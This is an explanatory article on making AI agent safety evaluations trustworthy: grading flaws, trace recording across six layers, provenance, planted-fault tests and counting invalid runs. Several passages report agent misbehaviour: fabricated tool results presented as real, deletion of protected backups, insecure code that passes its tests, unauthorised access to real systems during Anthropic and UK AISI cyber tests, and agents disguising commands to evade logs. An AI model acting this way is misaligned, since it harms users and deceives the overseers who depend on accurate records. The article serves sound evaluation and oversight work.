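The older scoring methods compared the final answer with a stored reference text. In this benchmark, the references described the task (for example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not include the temperature. The simplest method accepted an answer if it shared one longer word with the start of the reference, so an answer containing "weather" could pass whatever temperature it gave.

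On the same 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with this word matching and 5.6% with Gurram's program. The model executed no tool in 94% of these runs. It tended to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the framework's parser checked for a final answer first. If the parser found one, it ended the run without executing the call. The answer therefore gave the model's prediction of the tool's result, and the word matching accepted it because it named the right city or event.

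In a set of runs covering all 13 models, agents reported results without obtaining any tool output in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Gurram treats these figures as lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. The parser caused much of this behaviour. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model traces with no executed call, the model had written an action and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this framework and in 93.5% of runs with its own built-in tool-call format. In a test of honesty, such a framework would make some models appear habitually dishonest.

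### The effect that judges missed

Gurram also measured how much harm one wrong argument does. After a model wrote its first tool call, the software replaced one argument with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London, and ran the altered call. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, for a total of 1,085 pairs from seven models.

| Scoring method | Change in error rate, all pairs | Change where the altered run's calls executed cleanly |
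|---|---|---|
| Program that checks executed calls | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Majority vote of three judge models | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Word matching | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The judges' verdicts showed an effect about a ninth as large in all pairs and a fifth as large in the pairs with clean calls. The judges had already marked 67.2% of the unaltered runs as wrong, which left few that could change from right to wrong. They also could not tell that a temperature belonged to Manchester if the agent presented it as London's. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against scoring final answers with poor references, and weaker evidence against judges that can read the tool results.

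A bad argument can do little harm to a model that rarely runs tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, which made it look cautious in an earlier analysis, where it had appeared to reject 95% of the altered arguments. In a safety test, such an agent would look as harmless as one with a broken shell tool.

That analysis was part of the first two versions of the study, which relied on judges and reference texts. Gurram has since withdrawn several claims from those versions, including one that a simple monitor reduced false answers for every model that called tools. Most of the apparent benefit came from how often the monitor refused to answer.

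The benchmark's answer key was faulty too. For 360 of the 945 tasks that the program could check, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the request the agent received. The software that generated the tasks had often picked a product or date at random for the request and then picked again for the answer key. Scoring with the faulty key would have lowered the agents' average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, so Gurram rebuilt the correct calls from the requests.

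Human readers also misjudged traces. Three people labelled 100 traces using the uninformative references, and all three agreed on 91 of them. The program could check 85 of the 100 and disagreed with the majority on 18. When Gurram compared these 18 with the correct tool results, the program was right in 16, the majority was right in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the cases, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result. Only one person reviewed the disagreements, but the tool results left little room for opinion.

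The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the models are old, the tools are simple, and the framework did not give the models a description of the arguments each tool takes. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The method also depends on complete records. For 12,673 of the traces, including every run by an open-weight model, only the final answer and the number of steps survived, so the program could not check which calls had run.

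### Code that passes its tests

A coding agent's score usually comes from tests that check whether its code works, but these may not reveal whether an attacker can break into the program. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem et al., 2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven frameworks that had prompted GPT-4o mini to write secure code or repair known security flaws.

Each piece of code went through four levels of checking. The first checked for syntax errors, and the second ran the available functional tests. The third used Bandit, a program that searches Python code for common security problems. The fourth estimated how easily someone could exploit the code by awarding points for dangerous features. Code that passed the first two levels but failed either of the others counted as a possible silent failure, and a researcher reviewed it by hand.

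Suppose an agent has to fix a website that passes visitors' text to a shell command, and its repair leaves the dangerous command in place. The web input is worth 4 points and the shell command 10. The rules multiply the 10 by 1.5 because the input and the command occur together, and by 1.3 because this is the flaw that the task named. They add 10 more because the original flaw is still present:

4 + 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 + 10 = 33.5.

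Safe practices elsewhere in the code can subtract at most 10, so the repair stays well above the threshold of 15. It could still pass every functional test if the tests used only harmless text. Bai and colleagues describe a similar confirmed case, in which the agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command.

They confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of the traces. In about 82 of these (48.2%) the agent had left out a protection the code needed, in 52 (30.6%) it had introduced a new flaw, and in 36 (21.2%) its protection was inadequate. The true share of silent failures could be higher, because nobody reviewed code that had passed both security checks. But all the tasks concerned security and all the code came from one older model, so the 16.5% figure is weak evidence about coding agents in general.

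Some of the frameworks had one copy of the model review another's code, and in the confirmed cases these reviewers did not stop the flaw. They may have stopped others, since a case would not have been among the 170 if a reviewer had caught the flaw and the agent had fixed it.

### From event record to label

Security scanners can check code, but no such tool exists for most of what an agent does in a long run. Evaluators increasingly have a language model label the steps, and then review its labels. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes an open-source program from UK AISI and Meridian Labs that organises this work.

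Transect first numbers the model's outputs in order, so that every event has a place on one timeline. The timeline doesn't show how much time passed between outputs, which may be seconds or hours. The evaluator then chooses which attempts at the task to examine. By default, Transect selects the earliest successful attempt, or the earliest attempt if none succeeded. This default is risky in a safety test because the agent may have done damage in an attempt that failed.

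Two kinds of scanner then go through the record. A structural scanner extracts facts already in it, such as token counts, messages from a human operator and the points where the framework compacted the context. A judged scanner uses a language model to assign each part of the run to one of the evaluator's categories. Transect stores both sets of results in tables and displays them together, linking each label to the text it is based on so that a reviewer can check whether the label is right.

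Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated this on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7, working in OpenClaw, had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the 79 sub-agents that the main agent launched. The main agent also received 57 messages from a human operator who was there to solve practical problems, and the framework compacted its context eight times.

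The timeline began with a long period of sorting out permissions and tools, followed by a cycle of building and testing and then a long cycle of writing and reviewing. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Self-review and writing used about 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens, counting newly read text, while thinking up solutions used roughly 22,000. A score for the finished paper would not have shown how the work was divided.

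The method may partly explain the small share for ideas. Each output could have only one main label, so a hypothesis formed during debugging might count as debugging. The labels also covered only the main agent's outputs. Transect assigned the sub-agents' tokens to whatever the main agent was doing when it launched them, and by default it classifies a sub-agent by its instructions. If a sub-agent was told to polish the citations and came up with a new theory, its work would probably count as writing. In both outputs labelled as hypothesising, the main agent was handing theoretical work to a sub-agent.

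Some findings don't depend on a judge. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's paper in three public registries. They confirmed 20 of 46 and found matching titles for eight more. For the human-written paper on which the task was based, they confirmed 60 of 69 and found matching titles for five more. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but a reviewer would know to start with the 18 that had no match.

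### What the judge gets wrong

To see how stable the labels were, Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times. All five labels for the type of research activity matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). The labels for reflection and for interpreting evidence were less stable. But even stable labels can be wrong, because the model could make the same mistake all five times, and it was also the model used for the agent. Human experts would have to label a sample independently to show how often the labels were right.

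Small changes in a judge's instructions can change its verdicts considerably. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on the human-labelled traces. Agreement with the human majority, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. For a single judge, rewording the prompt moved kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at the sample, so it might do worse on new traces.

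Judges can lose context just as agents do. By default, Transect's built-in scanner for dividing a run into phases gives the judge 300 characters from each message and up to 2,400 characters of the task's instructions. If the rule about backups comes later in a long prompt, the judge doesn't receive it and could label the deletion of a backup as ordinary cleanup. The research-activity labels came from a custom scanner that gave the judge the full text of each output.

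Transect can check its labels with a second model call, but by default it uses the same model for both. This check covers labels with a confidence or agreement score below 0.6, plus a small random sample, so the judge's confident mistakes would usually go unreviewed.

### Who chooses the categories

The evaluator decides what the judge looks for. Suppose an evaluator sorts the steps of the server test into "looking for files", "freeing space" and "reporting". Deleting Monday's backup would fall under "freeing space", along with removing old cache files, and every label would be correct. A category for irreversible actions would make the deletion stand out.

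Evaluators also choose the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the size of the unit it labels and the statistics they compute. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they give evaluators many chances to find a pattern. If ten sets of categories each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false difference between two models, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Real sets would overlap, which would lower the figure, but an evaluator who publishes only the most striking result still misleads readers.

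Pilditch and colleagues recommend fixing the categories before analysing runs meant for comparison. Transect stores the definitions with the results, lets the judge answer "none of the above", and includes instructions for testing whether the labels change when the evaluator renames a category but keeps its definition. Anyone can then repeat the analysis with other categories, as long as the original traces exist.

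### Events that nobody recorded

Better judges and categories can't recover an event that is missing from the trace. Transect's documentation warns that an event may have happened even if there is no record of it. In the research run, Pilditch and colleagues traced how agents shared files and found 922 cases where one agent session read a file that another had written. The method missed some shell commands and direct messages between agents, so there were probably more exchanges. The purpose of 558 of these cases remained unclear.

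Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published up to August 2026 on recording and analysing what agents do. Existing methods capture some kinds of information much more consistently than others:

| Information | How consistently methods record it | What an evaluator may be unable to tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and results of model and tool calls | Commonly | What the agent asked for and what came back |
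| Times, token counts and costs | Commonly | Whether a run stalled or used an unusual amount of work |
| Links between agents or components | Less consistently | Whether a prohibition reached a sub-agent |
| The agent's stated reasoning | In fewer methods | Why it chose an action |
| Permissions in force | In fewer methods | Whether the action was allowed |

The survey mostly covers research methods, and commercial tracing products may record more or less. The gaps still matter for safety because an evaluator without this information could not diagnose a failure like the one where the prohibition never reached the sub-agent.

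Some programs try to fill such gaps afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues note that this reasoning is inferred, so it should not count as evidence of what the model considered. Converting traces from several frameworks into one format has a similar weakness, because fields with the same name may mean different things.

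Most recording happens inside the framework, where each call can be linked to the agent that made it and the reason for it. A fault in the framework can therefore affect the record as well as the run. A few methods record from outside the framework, for example at the operating system or a network gateway. They can catch activity that the framework missed, but someone then has to work out which agent caused it.

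### Traces that nobody searched

Evaluators can miss even a recorded event if its trace isn't in the collection they search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet.

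Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan, which relied on an AI agent's search, had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search makes another missed incident much less likely, but the first pass could only flag transcripts with a visible sign of access.

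UK AISI had a similar incident in its own cybersecurity tests that summer, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, dates the activity to 25–28 July. According to Cyber Daily, staff did not discover it until 28 July, but they began an investigation within an hour.

The investigators identified 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The transcripts were detailed enough for a second analysis months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcripts of the nine runs in which its model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the intended scope of the test.

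UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had added real-time monitoring of evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, and reassessed how it designs the tests. Real-time monitoring can help staff notice a problem sooner, but a monitor that reads only the agent's trace will miss whatever the trace leaves out, as would a reviewer reading the same trace months later.

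## Which layers an evaluation should expose

The faults described so far leave evidence in different places. An evaluator needs a list of attempts to find a refusal that a retry erased, and the text of the context to see that the model no longer had a rule. To rule out all of these faults, the evaluator needs a record from each of the six layers.

| Layer | Minimum record | Question it answers | Failure it reveals |
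|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Every request and every attempt, including failed ones, with the settings, the full reply and the version of the model that answered | How often did the framework ask, and what did the model write each time? | Refusals erased by retries; an unannounced change of model |
| Framework | Its version and settings, and every prompt edit, rejected call, retry, fallback and reason for stopping | What did the software change or decide by itself? | A parser that discards tool calls; an ignored setting |
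| Tool | The arguments as executed, the raw result, and the result as the model received it | Did the requested action run, and what came back? | An ignored filter; an error turned into empty text |
| State | The exact context at each model call, memory files before and after the run, and the subtasks and traces of sub-agents | What text did the model have when it acted? | A rule lost in a summary or a subtask |
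| Environment | Its condition before and after the run, read without the agent's tools | What changed? | A deletion missing from the trace; a false report of success |
| Grader | The evidence it received, its verdict and errors, and every excluded run with the reason | Why did this run get this score? | A crash scored as safe; a faulty answer key |

At the tool layer, an evaluation should expose both the original output of each tool call and the framework's version of it, because the framework may shorten or reword what the tool returned. If only the framework's version is saved, a reviewer who sees a list of three files can't tell whether the folder held more.

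An evaluation should check the environment separately because, as the end-to-end argument implies, a chain of success messages can't replace a final check. In the server test, a program on the host machine could list the backups before and after each run. Without the first list, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a missing backup had been there at the start. Each list should include a hash of every file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, because an agent could replace Monday's backup with an empty file of the same name. A test for leaks also needs a log of network traffic, since the lists wouldn't show whether an agent had copied a backup to an outside server.

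### Published advice and inference

No published source recommends this whole list. The closest is the "Harness Card" that Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include. Its fields cover the tools and their error format, whether any tools are hidden from the model, which errors trigger a retry, how the context is summarised, the stopping rule, the permissions, and whether anyone can audit failures after a run.

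The card describes a framework's policy, such as three attempts with growing pauses between them, so an evaluator still needs a log of what happened in each run.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also propose measuring "context retention", the share of relevant files, tests and constraints that are in the context at each step, but they have not yet done so. In the server test, this measure would show the step at which the rule about backups dropped out of the context.

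Anthropic's guide to evaluations has the best advice on the environment and the grader. It cites WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that checks the website's own data to confirm that an order exists, since a confirmation page could appear without one. The guide also recommends a reference solution for each task, to show that the task is possible and that the graders accept a known correct output. If a model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task itself is usually broken, according to the guide.

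A safety test also needs a check that its grader can recognize unsafe and invalid runs. If an agent never deletes a backup in 200 runs, the evaluator should run a short script that deletes one and confirm that the grader reports it. The evaluator should also run a script that crashes at the first command and confirm that the grader marks the run as invalid, not safe.

The last column below contains inferences of this kind, drawn from the failures already described. The middle column contains what the named sources recommend.

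| Layer | Published recommendation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Record the requested model, the model that answered and the settings (OpenTelemetry) | Record each attempt separately, including those the framework discarded |
| Framework | Disclose the rules for retrying, stopping and delegating (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | Log each occasion on which a rule took effect |
| Tool | Disclose the error format (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | Keep the raw result beside the edited one |
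| State | Disclose how the framework summarises, retrieves and remembers (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | Save the context for every decision, including those of sub-agents |
| Environment | Check the outcome in the environment itself (Anthropic) | Read it before the run too, without the agent's tools |
| Grader | Test it with a reference solution (Anthropic) | Test it with a planted violation and a planted crash, and list all exclusions |

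### Linking events with OpenTelemetry

Six logs are of little use if nobody can match their entries. OpenTelemetry's standard links the entries with spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call. It includes its own ID, the ID of the trace it belongs to and the ID of the span that started it, so the spans of a run form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows such a tree from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, with a span for the whole agent at the top and spans for its model calls and tool calls below.

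An evaluator can also use the ID of a tool call to match the model's request to its execution. If the model requests a deletion, for example, the evaluator can look for a tool span with the same ID. If there is none, either the call never ran or nobody recorded it.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define what such spans should contain. They leave most of the evidence that a safety evaluator needs optional:

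| Requirement | Fields for model and tool calls |
|---|---|
| Always | The kind of operation and, for model calls, the provider |
| In certain cases | The class of error, if the operation ended in one; the requested model and the conversation ID, if available |
| Recommended | The model that answered, settings such as temperature, token counts, the reason the model stopped, the tool's name and the ID of the call |
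| Only if the user opts in | System instructions, prompts, replies, tool definitions, tool arguments and tool results |

A trace can therefore follow the conventions and still show only that an agent used a shell tool for a fifth of a second, without the command or its output. Leaving out these details by default suits a company monitoring a live service, because prompts are large and may contain customers' data, but an evaluator has to change this setting before the first run.

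Even after opting in, an evaluator may not see retries, because OpenTelemetry's conventions for model and tool calls have no field for the attempt number. If the software creates one span for a whole series of retries, a success on the third attempt looks like a success on the first. OpenTelemetry's separate conventions for web requests do include a resend count, so an evaluator who also records those requests may recover the number of attempts, though not necessarily the discarded replies.

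The field for a tool's result applies only when the tool succeeds. When a tool fails, the conventions specify a broad class of error, such as "timeout", which may omit the cause. The conventions also have only one result field, with no way to distinguish the raw result from the version the model received.

Evaluators should also check the prompts. The conventions require messages to be recorded in the order the model received them, so a full capture should reveal a dropped rule. But software may shorten or filter the messages, and developers can add a step that alters them before storage, so evaluators need to know whether either happened.

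### A standard still in development

These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now sends readers to a separate repository. The conventions moved there in June 2026, and the new repository had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). In October the conventions still had the status "Development" (Fngi, 2026, *Day 29｜展望*).

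Fngi, a developer who writes about AI security, warns that renaming a field can cause a silent failure. A dashboard that searches for the old name keeps working but omits all data stored under the new one. If a safety evaluator's search for deletions relied on such a field, an update could make the number of deletions found fall to zero. Recording the version of the conventions with each trace would help explain such a drop.

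The standard has been moving towards what evaluators need. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, and version 1.41 added spans for whole workflows. The event could link a grader's verdict to the run it concerns. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are also in development, cover both work that a framework does locally and calls to remote agents.

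Products have begun to export traces in this form. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October Anthropic opened a public trial of trace export from its model interface, hosted agents and programming packages. This makes evidence easier to collect, but Anthropic's software still determines what gets sent.

### Linking information with PROV

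A tree of spans shows which operation started which, but not where a piece of text came from. PROV, a general provenance model that the web standards body W3C published in 2013, can represent that origin. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

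In the case where the rule about backups never reached the sub-agent, a PROV record would show that the summarising step used the user's request and generated the summary. It would also show that the main agent used the summary to generate the subtask, and that the sub-agent used the subtask when it deleted Monday's backup. A reviewer can follow these links back from the deletion to the subtask, the summary and the original request. The rule appears in the request but not in the summary, so it was lost in the summarising step.

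PROV has no terms for prompts, retries or refusals, so someone has to define them before different frameworks can share records. The recorded links also have to match what happened. For example, a framework could record that a sub-agent used a subtask but omit that it also read an old memory file.

Few traces contain such links at all. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, reconstruct them from ordinary logs. Their program treats each tool call as an activity and its inputs and outputs as entities. It links an item *eⱼ*, produced by call *j*, to a later call *i* if

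*K*(*eⱼ*) ∩ refs(*argsᵢ*) ≠ ∅, with *j* < *i*.

Here *K*(*eⱼ*) is the set of strings that identify the item, such as a file path, and refs(*argsᵢ*) is the set of items that the later call's arguments mention. If one call lists `/srv/backups/monday.tar` and a later call deletes the file at that path, the program links the two calls. The test might miss a command that deletes `/srv/backups/*`, because the command does not name the file.

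The program also looks for weaker evidence, such as shared search terms, and uses a language model to refine the graph. Reviewers can tell exact links, possible links and the model's changes apart and decide which to trust. Wu, Castelo and colleagues have hand-labelled 234 links in 10 traces and describe the early results as promising, but the program's accuracy is still uncertain because the full evaluation isn't finished.

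A correct link can still be misinterpreted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influence it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

### Planting faults to test the record

A trace may look complete but lack events, and a reader can't find these gaps by studying it. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains that in ordinary monitoring, an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A single transfer between services can also silently drop events while every service stays available and error rates stay low.

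An evaluator can test the record by causing faults on purpose and checking whether reviewers find them. Three faults would cover much of the ground:

| Planted fault | How to plant it | What reviewers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Let a permitted deletion go through, but block the confirmation so that the framework repeats the command | One request with two executions, the second of which failed because the file had already gone |
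| Ignored filter | Make the search tool return every file when the agent asks only for temporary ones | The filter in the executed request, and raw results that don't match it |
| Dropped instruction | Delete the rule about backups from a summary | A context that includes the rule, followed by one that doesn't |

If the trace lacked detail, reviewers would probably mistake the timeout for a failed deletion, the full list of files for a normal search result, and the dropped rule for disobedience.

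Whoever plants the faults should choose the runs at random, mix them with untouched runs and not tell the reviewers which are which. Reviewers should receive only the record the evaluation normally keeps. For each run, they should state whether anything went wrong and, if so, in which layer and whether it affects the safety verdict. The untouched runs show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

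If reviewers miss a planted fault, someone who knows where it is should look for it in the same trace. If that person can find it, the reviewers or their judge model need better instructions. If not, the evaluator has to record more. Runs with planted faults should not count towards the safety score, because the faults may change what the agent does.

If reviewers find all 10 planted timeouts, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, since reviewers with that rate would find all 10 about 5% of the time. If they find 30 out of 30, the rate could still be as low as about 90%. Neither result shows that they would notice a different kind of fault.

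Software that plants faults could also be used for other tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose shuffling the passages that a framework retrieves, and altering the numbers in tool results by small random amounts, to see whether the agent's final output changes. This experiment, which they haven't run, would test the agent's stability, but an evaluator could use the same runs to check whether the trace contains both the original and the altered number.

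Every trace can be checked to confirm that each tool call the model requested matches either an execution or a recorded rejection. If a run contains 48 requests, 45 executions and one rejection, two requests are unaccounted for. Numbering the events in order would reveal whether other events are missing.

It is also possible to detect later changes to a record. The usual method is a hash chain. The software stores each event *eᵢ* with a hash calculated from that event and the previous hash:

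*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*).

If anyone edits or removes an earlier event, the hashes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the log could recalculate the whole chain or cut off its end, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to a machine that the agent can't reach. The chain protects only what the software records, so if an agent disguises a command beforehand, as agents did in OpenAI's tests, the chain will preserve the false version.

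*From Agent Traces to Trust* finds few reports of tamper-evident traces among the 71 works it reviews, and none of the benchmarks in its catalogue covers the whole chain of provenance. The works were found by following citations from 15 starting points, so the review may have missed some, but tamper-evident traces don't appear to be common practice.

### Counting invalid runs

Even a good record will show that some runs were invalid. Suppose an evaluator runs the server test 200 times. The agent deletes a backup in 10 runs and leaves the backups alone in 150. In the remaining 40, a technical fault prevents any conclusion. The rate of unsafe behaviour depends on how the evaluator counts those 40:

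| Treatment of the invalid runs | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Excluded | 10 / 160 | 6.25% |
| Counted as unsafe | 50 / 200 | 25% |

If the model would have behaved unsafely in a share *q* of the invalid runs, the rate without faults would have been

(10 + 40*q*) / 200 = 5% + 20% × *q*.

Excluding the invalid runs means assuming that *q* is 6.25%, the same as in the valid runs. That is reasonable if a random provider outage caused the invalid runs, but not if the parser fails on long commands, because destructive commands tend to be long. If *q* were 50%, the overall rate would be 15%.

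The evaluator should therefore report how many runs were unsafe, safe and invalid, not only a rate. Readers can then calculate all three percentages and choose the one that fits their purpose. Someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a hospital's servers may care most about the 25%, even though it is unlikely that every invalid run would have ended badly.

The counts also matter when comparing models. Suppose a second model has 12 unsafe runs, 186 safe and 2 invalid. If invalid runs count as safe, the first model looks better, with an unsafe rate of 5% against 6%. If the evaluator excludes them, the second looks slightly better, with 6.1% against 6.25%. If every invalid run is counted as unsafe, the rate is 25% for the first model and 7% for the second. A table with a single percentage for each model would hide how much less the evaluator knows about the first.

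A fuller record can reduce the number of invalid runs. Suppose the software had saved every model request, and reviewers examined the 40 invalid runs. In 6 of them, the model had ordered the deletion of a backup before the tool failed. In 14, it had finished the job without touching the backups, and the fault came during scoring. The totals would become 16 unsafe, 164 safe and 20 invalid. The possible range for the unsafe rate would narrow from 5–25% to 8–18%, and the rate excluding invalid runs would rise to 8.9%.

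In the six added runs, the model made unsafe choices, although no backup disappeared. An evaluator judging the product might list these runs separately because the customer's files survived. Evaluators should set the rules for sorting such runs before anyone knows the scores. Otherwise they could look for technical excuses only in the unsafe runs, perhaps without meaning to.

These ranges don't account for sampling error. Even if excluding the invalid runs introduces no bias, 10 unsafe runs out of 160 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 11%. More runs would narrow that interval, but the gap between the best and worst cases will stay at 20 points if a fifth of the runs are still invalid.

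### What official rules require

Official rules require much less than the six-layer record. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements are mainly meant for monitoring systems in use, not for testing them before release. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the European Commission request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

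The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to what evaluators need. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories commit to giving the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample can be a whole agent run, and the Office can ask for more samples.

Five samples can show what a test looked like but can easily miss faults. In the example of 200 runs, there is a 32% chance that the five samples include no invalid runs and a 77% chance that they include no unsafe ones. Neither the Act's logging duty nor the Code's sampling commitment specifies that the record must include failed attempts, prompt edits or excluded runs.

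UK AISI and CAISI's advice on analysing transcripts can improve evaluation practice, but it doesn't require developers to give evaluators access to the layers that transcripts leave out.

### Cost and volume

Recording everything can produce a lot of data, but text takes up little storage space. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and framework, which used 261 million tokens over 1,800 runs. At about four characters per token, that is roughly one gigabyte, including the text that the frameworks sent again at each step.

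Longer runs need a more compact format. In the earlier example of an agent that sends about 40 million tokens over 200 steps, only 400,000 are new. The software can store each message once and list which messages were in the context for each model call. This preserves the exact context at about a hundredth of the size. A list of files with their hashes also takes far less space than a copy of the whole disk, though it can't restore a file that the agent destroyed.

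Adding tracing to a framework often costs more than storing the traces. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that each new framework takes substantial engineering time to instrument. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. A tool called Weaver then checks the resulting traces against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. Weaver can catch a missing or misnamed field, but a correctly named field can still contain a false value, so planted faults would still be useful.

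Evaluators can also store the full record of every run for a fixed period, then keep only the records of unsafe, invalid and disputed runs and a random sample of the rest. They need the sample because silent failures don't raise flags, but a small sample can easily miss them. If 30 of 10,000 runs contain a hidden fault, a random 1% sample has only a 26% chance of including at least one of the 30.

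The retention period for traces should be long. If Anthropic had deleted unflagged traces after 90 days, it might have had no record of the January incident that its staff discovered in August.

### Private data

Detailed records can expose secrets that nobody chose to log. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password on its command line. The tracing software copied the full command line into the information attached to every span, so the password reached the bank's monitoring vendor. Kröhling works for a company that sells tools for such problems, but the same leak could easily happen in an agent test, since agents often run commands that contain passwords.

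Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by filling the test environment with invented people, files and passwords. They can't do so when they test a live product with real customers, or when an agent reaches the internet and contacts someone outside the test.

For those cases, OpenTelemetry's conventions describe storing message contents separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers could then study timing and errors without permission to read the messages, while a few authorised reviewers could open them. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a common format for these references, so evaluators would have to agree on one with the developer.

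Removing private details can also destroy evidence. If the software replaces every password with the same word, a reviewer can't tell whether an agent sent a stranger the customer's real password or one it made up. The software would preserve that distinction if it gave each secret its own label, such as "password 3", and used that label wherever the secret appears. The trace should also mark each replacement, so nobody mistakes the label for text the model received.

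### Trade secrets and closed products

A company may fear that a full trace would reveal its system prompt, its method of summarising or other designs that competitors could copy. This is a serious objection to publishing every trace, but a much weaker one to showing them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Access can come in grades, each of which supports a different claim. One possible scale is:

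| Access | What the evaluator receives | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | The product's answers, and records from an environment that the evaluator controls | How often the product did harm in this test |
| Description of the framework | The company's account of its rules for retries, context and stopping | The same, with a list of framework faults that might explain the result |
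| Confidential traces | Model requests, contexts and executed tool calls | Whether harm in a particular run followed from the model's choice or from a framework fault |
| Supervised access to the software | Failed attempts, hidden prompts and permission to plant faults | How often the model itself chose to do harm, and how far the record can be trusted |

A company could answer some of an evaluator's questions without revealing its prompts. For example, the evaluator could supply the exact rule about backups, and the company's software could report whether the context for each model call contained that sentence. This would show when the rule disappeared. An exact search would miss a paraphrase in the summary, however, and the evaluator would have to trust the software. One way to check the software would be to remove an instruction deliberately and see whether it is reported missing.

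If the company allows none of this, testing the closed product can still be useful. The evaluator can supply the server, email account or database the agent works on and record what happens there. Those records show actual harm even when the evaluator can't see the framework's decisions. They can't show an attempted deletion that the product blocked internally, or whether the product called its model once or five times.

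An evaluator with access only to the product should limit the published claim to what the product did. The evaluator could report that, in 200 runs, the product deleted a protected backup in 10, left the backups intact in 150 and gave no usable result in 40, and add the product's version and the test dates. Although the backups survived in 150 of the 160 usable runs, these results wouldn't justify saying that the underlying model follows rules like the one protecting the backups about 94% of the time. More than 40 runs may also have been invalid, because a silent fault inside the product could have made some of the 150 look safe.
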